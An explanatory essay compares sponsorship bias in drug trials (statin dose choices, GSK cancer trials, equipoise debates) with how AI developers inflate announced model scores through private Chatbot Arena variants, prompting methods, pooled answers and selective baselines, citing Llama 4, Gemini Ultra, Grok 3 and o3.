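Drug companies may get favourable results so often because they test good drugs in large trials, and their figures may be accurate even when they chose the comparison themselves. This is a serious defence against much of the evidence so far, and statins are a good class of drugs for checking it. They lower LDL cholesterol, the kind that builds up in arteries, and measuring it in a laboratory leaves less room for judgment than a depression scale does. Several companies sold competing statins and tested them against each other. Two teams searched these trials for signs of sponsor influence and reached opposite conclusions.

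### Trials in which the payer predicted the winner

*Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* (Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues, 2007) covers 192 randomised trials that compared a statin with another statin or with a different kind of drug. Industry had funded 95 of them, and 70 did not disclose their funding. Bero and colleagues defined the test drug as the newer statin if a trial compared two, and as the statin if the other drug was of a different kind. They generally counted a result as favourable if the test drug did significantly better on at least one primary outcome and significantly worse on none.

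Industry-funded trials as a whole were no more likely than other trials to favour the test drug, but some were funded by makers of rival drugs, who would prefer the test drug to lose. Among the 95 industry-funded trials, the odds of a favourable result were 20 times as high (interval 4 to 93) if the test drug's own maker had paid, and the odds of a favourable conclusion were 35 times as high (7 to 168). Comparing industry-funded trials with all others can therefore miss a sponsorship effect when companies compete.

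An odds ratio of 20 means that the drug's odds of winning were 20 times as high, not that it won 20 times as often. If it won 10 of every 100 trials funded by other companies (an invented figure), it would win about 69 of every 100 funded by its own maker, or 33 and 91 at the two ends of the interval.

The interval is so wide because the test drug rarely won when its maker had not funded the trial, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. Suppose the drug won 40 of 65 trials that its maker funded and 2 of 30 that other companies funded. The odds ratio is 22, with an interval from about 5 to 102. One more win in the second group would lower the ratio to 14, one fewer would raise it to 46, and none would make it infinite. In the real data, when Bero and colleagues divided the trials by size, some groups contained no favourable outcomes and the odds ratio was infinite.

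Undisclosed funding is unlikely to explain the pattern. For it to do so, according to Bero and colleagues, nearly all the trials with undisclosed funding that favoured the test drug must have been funded by the rival drug's maker, and nearly all the others by the test drug's maker.

In 98 per cent of the trials, researchers measured only surrogate outcomes, such as cholesterol levels. LDL cholesterol has proved a good surrogate. *Novel Approaches to Lipid Management*, a review of cholesterol treatment, reports that each fall of 39 mg per decilitre in LDL on a statin reduces heart attacks, strokes and similar events by about a fifth. But a small difference in LDL between two statins can be statistically significant yet matter little to patients. Cholesterol readings also do not show side effects.

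### How Naci's team allowed for the dose

Bero and colleagues suggested that companies might be winning by testing unequal doses. They cited a review of 42 trials, almost all of which had compared statins at doses of unequal strength. Naci, Dias and Ades (2014), in *Industry sponsorship bias in research findings*, took the dose into account. They used a network meta-analysis of 183 trials, of which industry had sponsored 146, and measured the average change in LDL. Their method had four main steps:

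1. They treated each statin at each level of dose as a separate treatment, so a low and a high dose of atorvastatin counted as two treatments.
2. They linked the trials in a network, combining head-to-head results with indirect comparisons through a shared comparator such as a placebo.
3. In each industry-sponsored trial, they marked the group that the sponsor would presumably want to win. This was the group taking the sponsor's own drug, or the highest dose of it if the trial compared several.
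4. They estimated how much further LDL fell in the marked groups than the drug and dose would explain.

The extra fall in industry trials was only 1.77 mg per decilitre. The interval ran from a fall 11.12 larger to one 7.66 smaller, so the data are consistent with no sponsorship effect. When Naci and colleagues estimated each statin's effect separately from the industry trials and from the other trials, the industry trials showed larger effects at some doses and smaller effects at others. Industry trials also compared a statin with a placebo or similar control about as often as the other trials did (44 and 43 per cent).

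This is good evidence that companies' LDL figures are roughly right, but it does not rule out a meaningful bias. For a patient whose LDL starts at 165, an extra fall of 11 is about 7 per cent, which is more than the difference between some competing statins. Naci and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical test had little power. They rely more on the side-by-side estimates, but the estimates for independent trials came from only 37 studies and were often imprecise.

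*Randomised trials in context* (Pearce, Raman and Turner, 2015) cites the statin analysis as a warning against overgeneralising about industry bias. Generalising from statins to other drugs requires the same caution. Naci and colleagues chose LDL partly because it is hard to distort, and they could not study deaths because too few independent trials had measured them. They also suggest that statin makers may have found it difficult to gain an advantage through their choice of dose, because higher doses were widely known to lower cholesterol more.

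### Two accurate trials with opposite winners

Both teams can be right, as an invented example shows. Statins A and B are equally good:

| Daily dose | Fall in LDL on statin A | Fall in LDL on statin B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mg | 36% | 36% |
| 20 mg | 42% | 42% |
| 40 mg | 48% | 48% |

The maker of statin A runs ten trials of 20 mg of its drug against 10 mg of statin B, and wins them all by about 6 points. The maker of statin B runs ten trials of 40 mg of its drug against 20 mg of statin A, and also wins them all by about 6 points. A team that counts wins, as Bero's did, will find that the sponsor won all 20 trials.

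A team that allows for dose, as Naci's did, will find no sponsorship effect. Statin A at 20 mg lowers LDL by 42 per cent in both companies' trials, and an independent trial would find the same. Every figure is accurate, but the sponsors won through their choice of doses, and treating each dose as a separate treatment removes the effect of that choice from the analysis.

A doctor who reads only that statin A beat statin B may switch patients to a more expensive drug when doubling the dose of the old one would have worked as well.

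Naci and colleagues accept that companies choose their comparisons strategically. AstraZeneca, which makes rosuvastatin, funded all the trials in their network that compared it directly with Pfizer's atorvastatin, and Pfizer funded most of the trials comparing atorvastatin with older statins. Because Naci and colleagues define bias as an error in the estimated effect, they argue that such choices can skew the body of evidence without biasing any trial's result. That argument won't reassure a doctor who needed a different comparison from the ones the companies chose.

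Statin trials show how much the rival drug's dose can affect a comparison. In a trial cited by *Undertreatment or Overtreatment With Statins*, 10 mg of rosuvastatin lowered LDL by 46.7 per cent and 10 mg of atorvastatin by 36.4 per cent, a gap of about 10 points. *Comparison of the efficacy and safety of rosuvastatin 10 mg and atorvastatin* compared the same dose of rosuvastatin with 20 mg of atorvastatin, and the gap was only 1.9 points (44.6 against 42.7 per cent). The two trials had different patients, but the higher atorvastatin dose probably explains most of the difference. In *A randomized, open-label, parallel, multi-center Phase IV study*, which tested atorvastatin alone, 20 mg lowered LDL by about 9 points more than 10 mg did.

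The 1.9-point gap was statistically significant, but for a patient who starts at 165 mg per decilitre it amounts to only about 3 mg. If a fall of 39 mg prevents a fifth of heart attacks and strokes, a fall of 3 mg prevents less than 2 per cent of them.

These trials also support the sponsors' defence. *Novel Approaches to Lipid Management* reports that 40 mg of rosuvastatin performed modestly better than 80 mg of atorvastatin. AstraZeneca's drug was stronger, milligram for milligram, though the choice of dose affected how large its advantage appeared.

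Comparing two statins at equal milligrams may be unfair because one can be stronger per milligram. *Sequential Cohort Design Applying Propensity Score Matching to Analyze the Comparative Effectiveness* cites a review in which 20 mg of simvastatin lowered LDL by 32 per cent, while 10 mg of atorvastatin lowered it by 37 per cent. A company could reasonably compare two statins at their usual starting doses, at doses that lower LDL equally or at their highest approved doses. Each comparison answers a different question, and a sponsor can choose the one that suits its drug.

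### How a company can win without tilting the test

Sponsors' large trials can have a high success rate without being biased, because companies drop most weak drugs before that stage. Suppose a company has 100 candidate drugs, of which 30 work. Small early studies let through 24 of the 30 that work and 7 of the 70 that don't. If a large trial detects a working drug 90 per cent of the time, about 22 of the 31 large trials will succeed, or 70 per cent. Without the early studies, the company would run 100 large trials, and about 29 per cent would succeed.

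Larger trials also help. The trial with the 1.9-point gap had 996 patients. If patients' results vary with a standard deviation of 15 points (an assumed figure), a trial of that size has about an even chance of detecting a true difference of 1.9 points. A trial with 200 patients would have about a one-in-seven chance. Companies can usually afford the larger trial.

A legal settlement made it possible to check a sponsor's full record. In 2004 GSK, the maker of paroxetine, agreed with the State of New York to set up a public registry of all its trials, published or not. Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues (2013), in *Treatment Success in Cancer*, compared GSK's 40 cancer trials with 77 by a publicly funded Canadian group. Some trials made more than one comparison, so the percentages below refer to comparisons:

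| | GSK | Canadian group |
|---|---|---|
| New treatment significantly better | 42% | 25% |
| New treatment better, in the investigators' judgment | 80% | 44% |
| Survival was the primary outcome | 6% | 48% |
| Tested drugs against nausea and vomiting | 74% | 17% |

Unpublished trials cannot explain why GSK did better, because Djulbegovic and colleagues included them. The two groups mostly tested different things. GSK had a very successful drug against nausea, while the Canadian group more often tried to help patients live longer. The average benefit in anti-nausea drug trials was almost the same in both groups, as was the average effect on survival in the trials that reported it. These comparisons are too small to exclude a moderate difference, but they fit the innocent explanation. The investigators' optimism fits it too. In both groups, they preferred the new treatment nearly twice as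 often as it was significantly better.

The placebo trials fit this account less well. The two groups used a placebo or no treatment as the control about equally often, but GSK's drug was significantly better in all 11 of these comparisons, while the Canadian group's treatments were significantly better in only 3 of 10. Djulbegovic and colleagues ask whether there was any real doubt about what GSK's placebo trials would show. GSK's overall advantage faded over the three decades they studied, perhaps because large improvements became harder to find or because critics had made companies more careful about design.

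### The dispute over "design bias"

Fries and Krishnan (2004), in *Equipoise, design bias, and randomized controlled trials*, defended trials with predictable results. They examined 45 abstracts of company-sponsored trials from a 2001 rheumatology conference, and all 45 favoured the sponsor's drug. They attributed this mainly to "design bias", meaning that companies use what they already know about a drug to design trials likely to succeed. Fries had often taken part in such planning, and the article describes how staff and consultants choose the patients, doses, length, outcomes and comparators most likely to give a positive result that the FDA will accept.

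Fries and Krishnan think this is not necessarily bad, because a company needs to be fairly confident in a drug before spending hundreds of millions of dollars on trials, and patients benefit if fewer of them receive useless or toxic drugs. But their term covers both dropping weak drugs, which can still leave the remaining trials fair, and picking a comparator or dose that the company's drug can easily beat, which may make a trial unfair. The 45 abstracts cannot show which practice mattered more, especially as 32 of the trials had a placebo group.

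Benjamin Djulbegovic, a cancer researcher, takes nearly the opposite view. He argues that researchers should run a trial only if there is substantial uncertainty, known as equipoise, about which treatment is better. Otherwise some patients will receive a treatment researchers already believe is worse, and the trial will teach doctors little. If funders followed this rule, new treatments should prove better about half the time. *The uncertainty principle and industry-sponsored research* (2000), which Djulbegovic wrote with colleagues, examined 136 trials for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. New treatments did better in 74 per cent of commercially funded trials and 53 per cent of those with non-profit funding.

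*Controlled trials are for reducing uncertainties*, by Djulbegovic and Howard Mann in the James Lind Library, describes what can happen when researchers ignore the rule. It cites 63 trials of biologics in patients with very active rheumatoid arthritis. In 54 of them, the control group received a placebo or a treatment known not to work, so more than 9,000 patients went without drugs that might have helped. Hróbjartsson and colleagues cite a study in which about half the doctors said they would enrol a patient in a trial of this kind even though they considered the comparator inappropriate.

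Fries and Krishnan reply that patients choose whether to enter a trial, not which treatment they will get in it. Suppose usual care reduces pain by 20 per cent and researchers expect a new drug to reduce it by 40 per cent. A patient who enters a trial comparing the two can expect an average reduction of 30 per cent, so entering is better than staying out even though the trial's result is predictable.

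The critics raised several objections:

- Schimetta and colleagues (2004), in *Equipoise, design bias and randomized controlled trials*, agreed that companies cannot afford to run trials they expect to fail. But they insisted that patients in the control group must still get standard treatment, whatever the average benefit of taking part.
- Ashcroft (2004), in *Ethics of randomised controlled trials*, pointed out that a favourable result does not prove that the sponsor was certain of it beforehand. He also warned that the design most flattering to a drug may not answer the doctor's question. A trial might measure pain, for example, when patients care more about being able to move.
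- Felson and Glantz (2004), in *A surplus of positive trials*, doubted that foresight could explain 45 successes in 45 trials. Trials typically have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real benefit, so about a fifth should fail even if every drug works.

Felson and Glantz's objection is the most damaging to Fries and Krishnan's explanation. If each trial had an 80 per cent chance of success, the chance of 45 successes in a row would be about 1 in 23,000. Even at 95 per cent, it would be only about 1 in 10. Some unsuccessful trials probably never reached the conference, or were presented there with a more favourable outcome emphasised. GSK's full record also supports the objection, since its new cancer treatments were significantly better less than half the time, although cancer drugs may be harder to predict than arthritis drugs.

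According to *Uncertainty and novel clinical trial designs in oncology*, equipoise is still the usual ethical standard for conventional trials but is harder to apply to newer trials that change their design as results come in.

### Evidence that could separate picking winners from tilting the test

If sponsors win because they pick better drugs, their trials should look different from those of sponsors that win by design:

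| Evidence | If sponsors pick winners | If sponsors tilt the test |
|---|---|---|
| Trials of the same two drugs with different sponsors | The same drug usually wins | The winner changes with the sponsor |
| Trials of the same two drugs at doses of equal strength | The sponsor's drug stays ahead | Its lead shrinks or disappears |
| Doses that competing companies choose for the same two drugs | Similar | Each company's choice favours its own drug |

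In psychiatry, the first comparison suggests that picking winners isn't the full explanation, because drugs did better in their makers' trials in both the antipsychotic abstracts and Oostrom's same-pair comparison. But selective publication could produce the same pattern, so researchers also need the unpublished trials. For statins, Bero's odds ratio of 20 nearly meets this test, but the makers of rival drugs may have tested the newer statin against stronger comparators than its own maker did. The test is impossible for rosuvastatin and atorvastatin in Naci's network, because AstraZeneca paid for every direct comparison of the two.

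Trials of diabetes drugs provide a rough check on whether dose is the whole explanation. *Factors Associated with Results and Conclusions of Trials of Thiazolidinediones* (Rattinger and Bero, 2009) covers 61 trials of these drugs, also called glitazones. The doses were nearly always within the standard range, but the conclusions favoured the glitazone in 26 of the 30 trials funded by its maker and in only one of the six funded by other drug companies. Part of the gap may come from the comparator, since 13 of the makers' 30 trials used a placebo, compared with one of the other six. Six trials are also very few, and a dose within the standard range can still favour one side, as some of the antipsychotic trials showed.

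Researchers could run a better test with existing statin data. Naci's network estimates each statin's effect at each dose, so they could use it to predict which drug should win any given comparison. They could then count how often each company chose doses at which its own drug was bound to win, and how often its competitors did the same in trials of the same two drugs. Neither Bero's team nor Naci's reported such a count.

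## Many model variants tested, one published: the Chatbot Arena leaderboard

A drug company that drops weak candidates early can get favorable results in most of its large trials without biasing any of them. AI developers also choose among candidates. Near the end of a project, a developer usually has several variants of a new model, with different final training and different strengths. If it tests them all on a public leaderboard, releases the one with the highest score and keeps the other scores private, the published score reflects both the model's quality and luck. The dispute over Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking of AI models, is largely about how much each contributes.

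### How votes become a rating

University researchers launched Chatbot Arena in May 2023. Its operator later took the name LMArena and now calls itself Arena. In each contest, called a battle, a visitor to the site types a question or request, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better answer or declares a tie.

Counting wins alone would favour a model that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that finds the set of scores that best fits all the votes. The chance that one model beats another depends only on the gap between their scores:

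chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

A model 100 points ahead of another should win 64 per cent of their battles, and one 10 points ahead should win 51 per cent. A 10-point lead therefore makes little difference to users, but it can move a model up several places because many models have similar scores.

### Counting the private variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 developers. The public records leave out battles with unreleased models, so the team also collected 5,864 battles from the site between January and March 2025. They prompted the anonymous models to identify themselves, and many of the replies included a developer's name.

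Singh and colleagues found 27 private variants from Meta this way, ten from Google and seven from Amazon, but none from academic laboratories. Arena's separate ranking for tasks with images had 16 more from Meta. The count is approximate, because models can misidentify their developer and the researchers could not match 14 models to one. It also covers the weeks before Meta released Llama 4, when Meta was probably testing more than usual. Some of the 27 may have been candidates for different products, since Meta released two Llama 4 models at once.

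Singh and colleagues did not have the private scores, so they could not check whether the score Meta published was its best. Eight of the 13 authors worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. But Arena acknowledged that it had helped Meta test Llama 4 before release, as it had many other developers, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*.

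### The best of several equally good variants

Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants. Each measured score is the true score plus a random error, because different voters would have produced a slightly different result. Any one score is as likely to be too low as too high. The highest of the ten scores is too low only if all ten are, and the chance of that is 1 in 1,024.

The same reasoning shows how far the best score will typically exceed the true score. The best of ten scores stays below a given level only if all ten do. For that to have an even chance, each score must have a 93.3 per cent chance (0.5^(1/10)) of doing so. If the errors follow a normal distribution, that level is 1.5 standard errors (the typical size of the random error) above the true score. For 27 variants, each score needs a 97.5 per cent chance, and the level is almost 2 standard errors above. The average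 excess is about the same, at 1.54 standard errors for ten variants and 2.00 for 27.

Singh and colleagues calculate that the standard error of an Arena score is about 347 points divided by the square root of the number of votes, if the model's opponents are about as good as it is. This gives the following average excess from luck alone:

| Equally good variants tested | Excess in standard errors | Excess with 1,000 votes each | Excess with 3,000 votes each |
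|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

Singh and colleagues give a higher figure, 17.7 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, because their approximation overstates the average. In its reply to the study, Arena put the excess in the same situation at about 11 points. The two sides therefore roughly agree on the size of the effect when variants are equally good.

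Singh and colleagues also tested the effect on the real leaderboard by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly objected that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap was ordinary statistical noise. Chance would produce a gap at least that wide about a quarter of the time. The criticism still holds, because a developer that can publish the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise.

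New votes reduce the excess. If Arena pools old and new votes, an excess of 13 points after 3,000 votes falls to about 6 after another 3,000 and to about 1 after another 27,000. Arena therefore argues that the bias quickly disappears. But developers announce their scores at launch, before many new votes have come in, so the bias lasts longest in their publicity.

### When the variants really differ

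In practice the variants usually do differ, and testing many helps the developer find a better model. Suppose the true scores of 27 variants average 1,200 with a standard deviation of 20 points, a figure Singh and colleagues use as an illustration. With 3,000 votes each, random error has a standard deviation of 6.3 points, so the measured scores have a standard deviation of 21 (√(20² + 6.3²)). The highest measured score will average about 42 points above 1,200.

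Most of that gain is real. Differences between the variants account for 91 per cent of the variance in the measured scores (20²/21²), so about 38 of the 42 points come from choosing a better model, which is ordinary product development, and about 4 come from luck. If new voters tested the released model, it would score about 1,238.

The two sides disagreed most about this case. According to *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from Arena, testing 20 variants raised the best score by 100 points in the original study's simulation. Arena objected that this result depended entirely on how much the researchers assumed the variants differed. It also said that the simulation mixed real differences between variants with random error, and that helping developers choose their best model is part of a benchmark's job.

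Singh and colleagues revised the simulation, which now generates battles and calculates scores with the Bradley-Terry model. The gain from 20 variants fell to about 50 points, although a summary in the revised study still gives 100 points for ten variants. They also added separate calculations for identical and differing variants, and argued that differing variants are more realistic. That is probably right, but they call the whole gain "bias", which is misleading when most of it comes from choosing a better model.

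Their complaint about fairness is stronger. Suppose a second developer's variants average 1,220, and it submits just one without knowing which is best. On average, that variant will score 1,220 and rank below the first developer's model, even though the first developer's typical variant is 20 points worse. The ranking of the two released models is correct, but it partly reflects which developer tested more variants. Arena replied that any developer may submit as many variants as the site has room for, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But it also promised to state explicitly that all developers can test several variants, which suggests the policy had not made this clear.

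Singh and colleagues also tested two different versions of a larger Cohere model, both of which had been strong candidates for release. The versions scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models between them. If the two versions were equally good, a gap that wide would arise only about 3 per cent of the time, so at least part of it probably reflected a real difference in quality.

If developers published all their variants' scores, readers could estimate how much of the winner's lead was luck. If 27 variants received 3,000 votes each, a standard deviation of about 6 points among their scores would suggest that the variants were equally good and the winner was lucky, while a standard deviation of 21 would suggest real differences. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, asked for this information in a footnote to any top score. He was disappointed by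 Arena's first response, that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases. That rule stops a developer from attaching one variant's score to another, but the developer can still release whichever variant scored highest.

### What a higher score measures

Even a real gain on the leaderboard shows only that Arena's voters prefer the model's answers. The score resembles a surrogate outcome in a drug trial because it may improve more than the model's usefulness does. Willison says voters tend to favour bulleted lists and answers of a certain length.

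Private testing also gives developers more of the voters' questions, which they can use in training. Some questions recur: 7.3 per cent of those that Cohere received from the site in December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January. To see how much such data might help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model with different amounts of it. They tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions taken from the site, with another AI model as the judge:

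| Share of training data from the Arena | Wins against a Meta model on ArenaHard | Correct answers on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model became much better at answering the kind of question that visitors to the site ask, but no better on the general test. Arena objected that ArenaHard has no human voters and does not represent the live leaderboard. The experiment therefore can't show how many points a developer would gain there. It also doesn't show that Meta or any other developer trained its models this way.

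### The Llama 4 model that Meta did not release

Meta announced Llama 4 on 5 April 2025. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised a leaderboard score of 1,417 for "an experimental chat version" of Maverick, one of the two new models. The score put Maverick second, but the version people could download was a different one. Interconnects' *Llama 4* called this "sneaky" and criticised Meta for not releasing the model behind its main marketing claim.

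Meta had tuned the listed version for conversation. Arena published more than 2,000 of that version's battles, which showed that it consistently gave longer, more heavily formatted answers, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The released version ranked 32nd when Arena added it about a week after the launch, Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reported. It did somewhat better with Epoch AI, whose *Llama 4 Maverick* places it 15th of the 101 models the research group was tracking at the time.

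Luck is unlikely to explain a fall of 30 places. Cohere's two versions were 38 points apart with only nine models between them, and choosing the best of 27 variants would add about 13 to 22 points through luck. Most of the fall probably came from real differences between the two versions of Maverick, at least in how much voters liked them.

Meta told reporters that it experimented with many versions, that this one was optimised for chat, and that it was curious to see what developers would do with the open model. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the leaderboard's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, and that the listed model had "Experimental" in its name. Arena replied that Meta had misread its policy and should have made clearer that it had customised the model to please voters. Careful readers could tell from the word "experimental" that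 the listed version was unusual, but not that the downloadable version would do much worse.

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, was blunter in a January 2026 interview with the Financial Times. Slashdot's *Results Were Fudged* quotes him as saying that the results were "fudged a little bit". He said that the team had used different models for different tests to get higher scores, and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was very upset and lost confidence in everyone involved.

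LeCun's account fits what was already known about the leaderboard, but it is weak evidence of anything more. He had played almost no part in Meta's language models since the first Llama, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, and he was leaving to start his own AI company after disagreements with Meta's management. His remark about several benchmarks suggests that the problem went beyond Chatbot Arena, but in the quoted passages he does not say which models the team used for which tests.

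### The leaderboard's rules in late 2026

Arena has since closed the gap in its rules that the Llama 4 episode exposed. The rules in force in October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, require a developer that wants a score listed before the official release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Arena also keeps a public list of models it has retired from battles, which meets another of Singh and colleagues' demands.

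The rules still allow developers to test several variants privately and publish one. Arena gives each variant an anonymous label, collects at least 1,000 votes unless the developer withdraws the variant sooner, and shares the result only with the developer. If the developer then releases the model, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in. In its 2025 reply, Arena had promised to mark scores as preliminary until they had 2,000 new votes, but only for developers that had tested more than ten models in parallel. The current rule covers every model tested before release, but does not state how many new votes are enough.

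The rules do not require anyone to publish the number of unreleased variants or their scores. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and limit each developer to, for example, three private variants at a time. The later conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* still describes private testing and selective disclosure as a source of biased scores. Nobody seems to have counted private variants again since early 2025, so it is unclear how common the practice is now.

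Arena has some reason not to publish every result. Visitors enjoy trying models before release, and developers might submit fewer if every weak variant left a public record. Developers could instead use their own paid raters to choose among variants, and outsiders would then know even less about the selection. But Arena could publish the number of variants and their scores without revealing what each one was.

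Most of the missing scores belong to models that the public cannot use, whereas the unpublished antidepressant trials that Erick Turner's team found in the FDA's files tested drugs that doctors were prescribing. The missing scores matter mainly because they would show how much luck contributed to the published score. The leaderboard has no equivalent of the FDA's files, but Arena and the developers have the scores and could release them. Outsiders can also retest a released model far more cheaply than a drug. Voters exposed the weaker Maverick within about a week, while a new antidepressant trial needs patients and many months. Retesting is harder if a model runs only on its developer's computers, because the developer can withdraw it. Arena requires such models to stay available for only 30 days after launch.

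## Prompts, attempts and baselines in AI developers' announced scores

A developer that announces a new model usually publishes its scores on several benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a method for marking the answers. Developers usually run these tests themselves, whereas Chatbot Arena relies on outside voters. They also choose which models to compare with their own, and either test rival models or copy the scores their makers published. Test conditions therefore affect the comparison, as doses do in a head-to-head drug trial.

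### How one model gets several scores

A prompt is the text that a model receives with each question. It may include worked examples or an instruction to reason step by step. Small changes in its wording can affect how a model performs. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, draws on more than 500 benchmark runs in which 14 models worked as agents, carrying out tasks in several steps. The agents often coped with technical faults but failed when someone reworded a request without changing its meaning.

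Scores also depend on the tools and computation a model is given. A model that can run code will make fewer arithmetic mistakes, and one that can search the web may find the benchmark's answers there. Many models can also reason for longer before they answer, which costs more and often raises the score. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that draft US government guidance raises both web access and reasoning effort as concerns.

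Marking can also change the score. Automatic tests mark the 730 programming tasks in SWE-bench Pro. According to LayerLens' *What a benchmark score actually measures*, OpenAI recommended the benchmark in February 2026 but withdrew the recommendation in July, after human reviewers had found 249 of the tasks defective. Some of the tests enforced details that the instructions never mentioned, so correct solutions could fail. A model that passes 80 per cent of the 481 sound tasks and 20 per cent of the defective ones would score about 60 per cent on the full set, but 80 per cent if its developer left out the defective tasks.

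Researchers use the term "elicitation" for the work of getting a model's best performance in a test. Developers have good reason to do this thoroughly for their own models in a product launch, but less reason in tests for dangerous abilities, where they welcome a low score.

### What several attempts do to a score

If a model has a 30 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance that five independent attempts all fail is 0.7⁵, or 17 per cent. A developer that counts the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds can therefore report 83 per cent instead of 30 per cent.

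On a whole benchmark the gain is usually smaller, because some questions are easy for the model and others are beyond it. These three invented models all average 30 per cent on a single attempt:

| How the model's successes are spread | One attempt | Any of five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| A 30% chance on every question | 30% | 83% |
| Always solves 20% of questions, solves another 20% half the time, never solves the rest | 30% | 39% |
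| Always solves 30% of questions, never solves the rest | 30% | 30% |

Counting a question as solved if any attempt succeeds makes sense when the user can recognise a right answer, as a programmer can by running tests on the code. But a student who gets five different answers to a history question can't tell which to believe.

Another method is to take many answers to each question and submit the most common one. Nobody has to recognise the right answer, so a company could build this into a product, although 64 answers cost roughly 64 times as much as one. Voting helps most on questions where the model's wrong answers differ from one another. If the right answer comes up 30 per cent of the time and the wrong ones are all different, the right answer will almost always win among 64 attempts. But if one wrong answer comes up 40 per cent of the time, the right one will win only about 17 per cent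 of such votes.

### Gemini Ultra against GPT-4

Google announced its Gemini Ultra model in December 2023. In its technical report, Google claimed that the model had the best results yet on 30 of 32 benchmarks and was the first to reach human-expert performance on MMLU, a general knowledge test of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. Google's product page listed MMLU scores of 90.0 per cent for Gemini Ultra, 89.8 for human experts and 86.4 for OpenAI's GPT-4. Google noted there that the evaluations of earlier models used different prompting techniques.

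OpenAI obtained its 86.4 per cent for GPT-4 with the standard method, in which the model is given five example questions with answers and then answers once. Google's 90.0 per cent came from a more elaborate procedure, which the newsletter thezvi quotes from the technical report. Gemini produced 32 answers to each question, reasoning step by step. If enough of them agreed, Google used the most common answer. Otherwise it used the answer the model gave without step-by-step reasoning. Google set the required level of agreement using a separate set of questions.

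The technical report gave scores for both models under several methods:

| Method on MMLU | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five examples, one answer | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| Most common of 32 reasoned answers | 85.0% | 87.3% |
| The same, with the fallback to a direct answer | 90.0% | 87.3% |

Gemini Ultra scored higher than GPT-4 only with the fallback rule, which added 5 points to its score and nothing to GPT-4's. With the standard method, it also scored well below the human experts, so the claim that it outperformed them depended on the procedure as much as on the model.

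Google explained that its approach let Gemini think more carefully before answering hard questions. This was reasonable to measure, and Google had tested GPT-4 the same way. It could have advertised 90.0 against 87.3, and Gemini would still have led. By using 86.4 instead, Google made the lead look about a point larger and, more importantly, compared scores from two different procedures. The technical report included the matching figures, but The Decoder noted that Google did not put them "on the big stage".

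On other benchmarks with comparable conditions, the two models were closer than the 30 wins suggest. *Gemini vs. GPT4*, by patrickvonplaten, a user of the AI platform Hugging Face, lists Gemini ahead by 53.2 to 52.9 on a mathematics test and by 83.6 to 83.1 on a set of reasoning tasks, and GPT-4 ahead by 95.3 to 87.8 on a test of common sense. These are only a few of the 32 benchmarks, and a critic chose them.

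About a week after the launch, Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, used a complex prompting method called Medprompt+ to raise GPT-4's MMLU score to 90.10 per cent, The Decoder reported. Gemini's unrounded score was 90.04 per cent, so GPT-4 took the record by about eight questions. Better prompting had raised GPT-4's score almost 4 points above its published figure, which was more than the lead Google had advertised.

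### Grok 3 and the 64 pooled answers

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 3 in February 2025 with a chart of results on AIME 2025, an American competition for strong school mathematicians. The chart showed Grok 3's reasoning version at 93 per cent and OpenAI's o3-mini-high at about 87. Grok's figure was the result of pooling 64 answers to each question and taking the most common, a method known as cons@64. OpenAI's figure was for single attempts, and the chart had no pooled score for its model.

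OpenAI employees objected, and the technology site TechCrunch reported at the time that both new Grok reasoning models scored below o3-mini-high on single attempts. Pooling attempts works well on AIME because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so wrong attempts can easily give different answers. The test has only 30 questions across its two papers, so Grok's advertised lead amounted to about two questions.

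Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, replied that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts. A few months earlier, OpenAI had shown pooled scores for its o1 model in a lighter shade above the single-attempt score, much as xAI's chart did. But OpenAI's charts compared its own models with each other, while in xAI's chart the extra attempts changed which company came first.

An outside commentator then charted pooled scores for more of the models. Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter, pointed out that nobody outside the companies knew how much computation each score had taken. A developer could give every model the same number of attempts and still let one use far more computation on each attempt.

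### o3 on FrontierMath

When OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024, it said that o3 had solved more than 25 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that professional mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI. It said that every model then on the market solved less than 2 per cent. Mark Chen, who led research at the company, said during the presentation that the result came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that o3 had used a lot of computation to answer. OpenAI's chart also showed a lower score for o3 with less computation.

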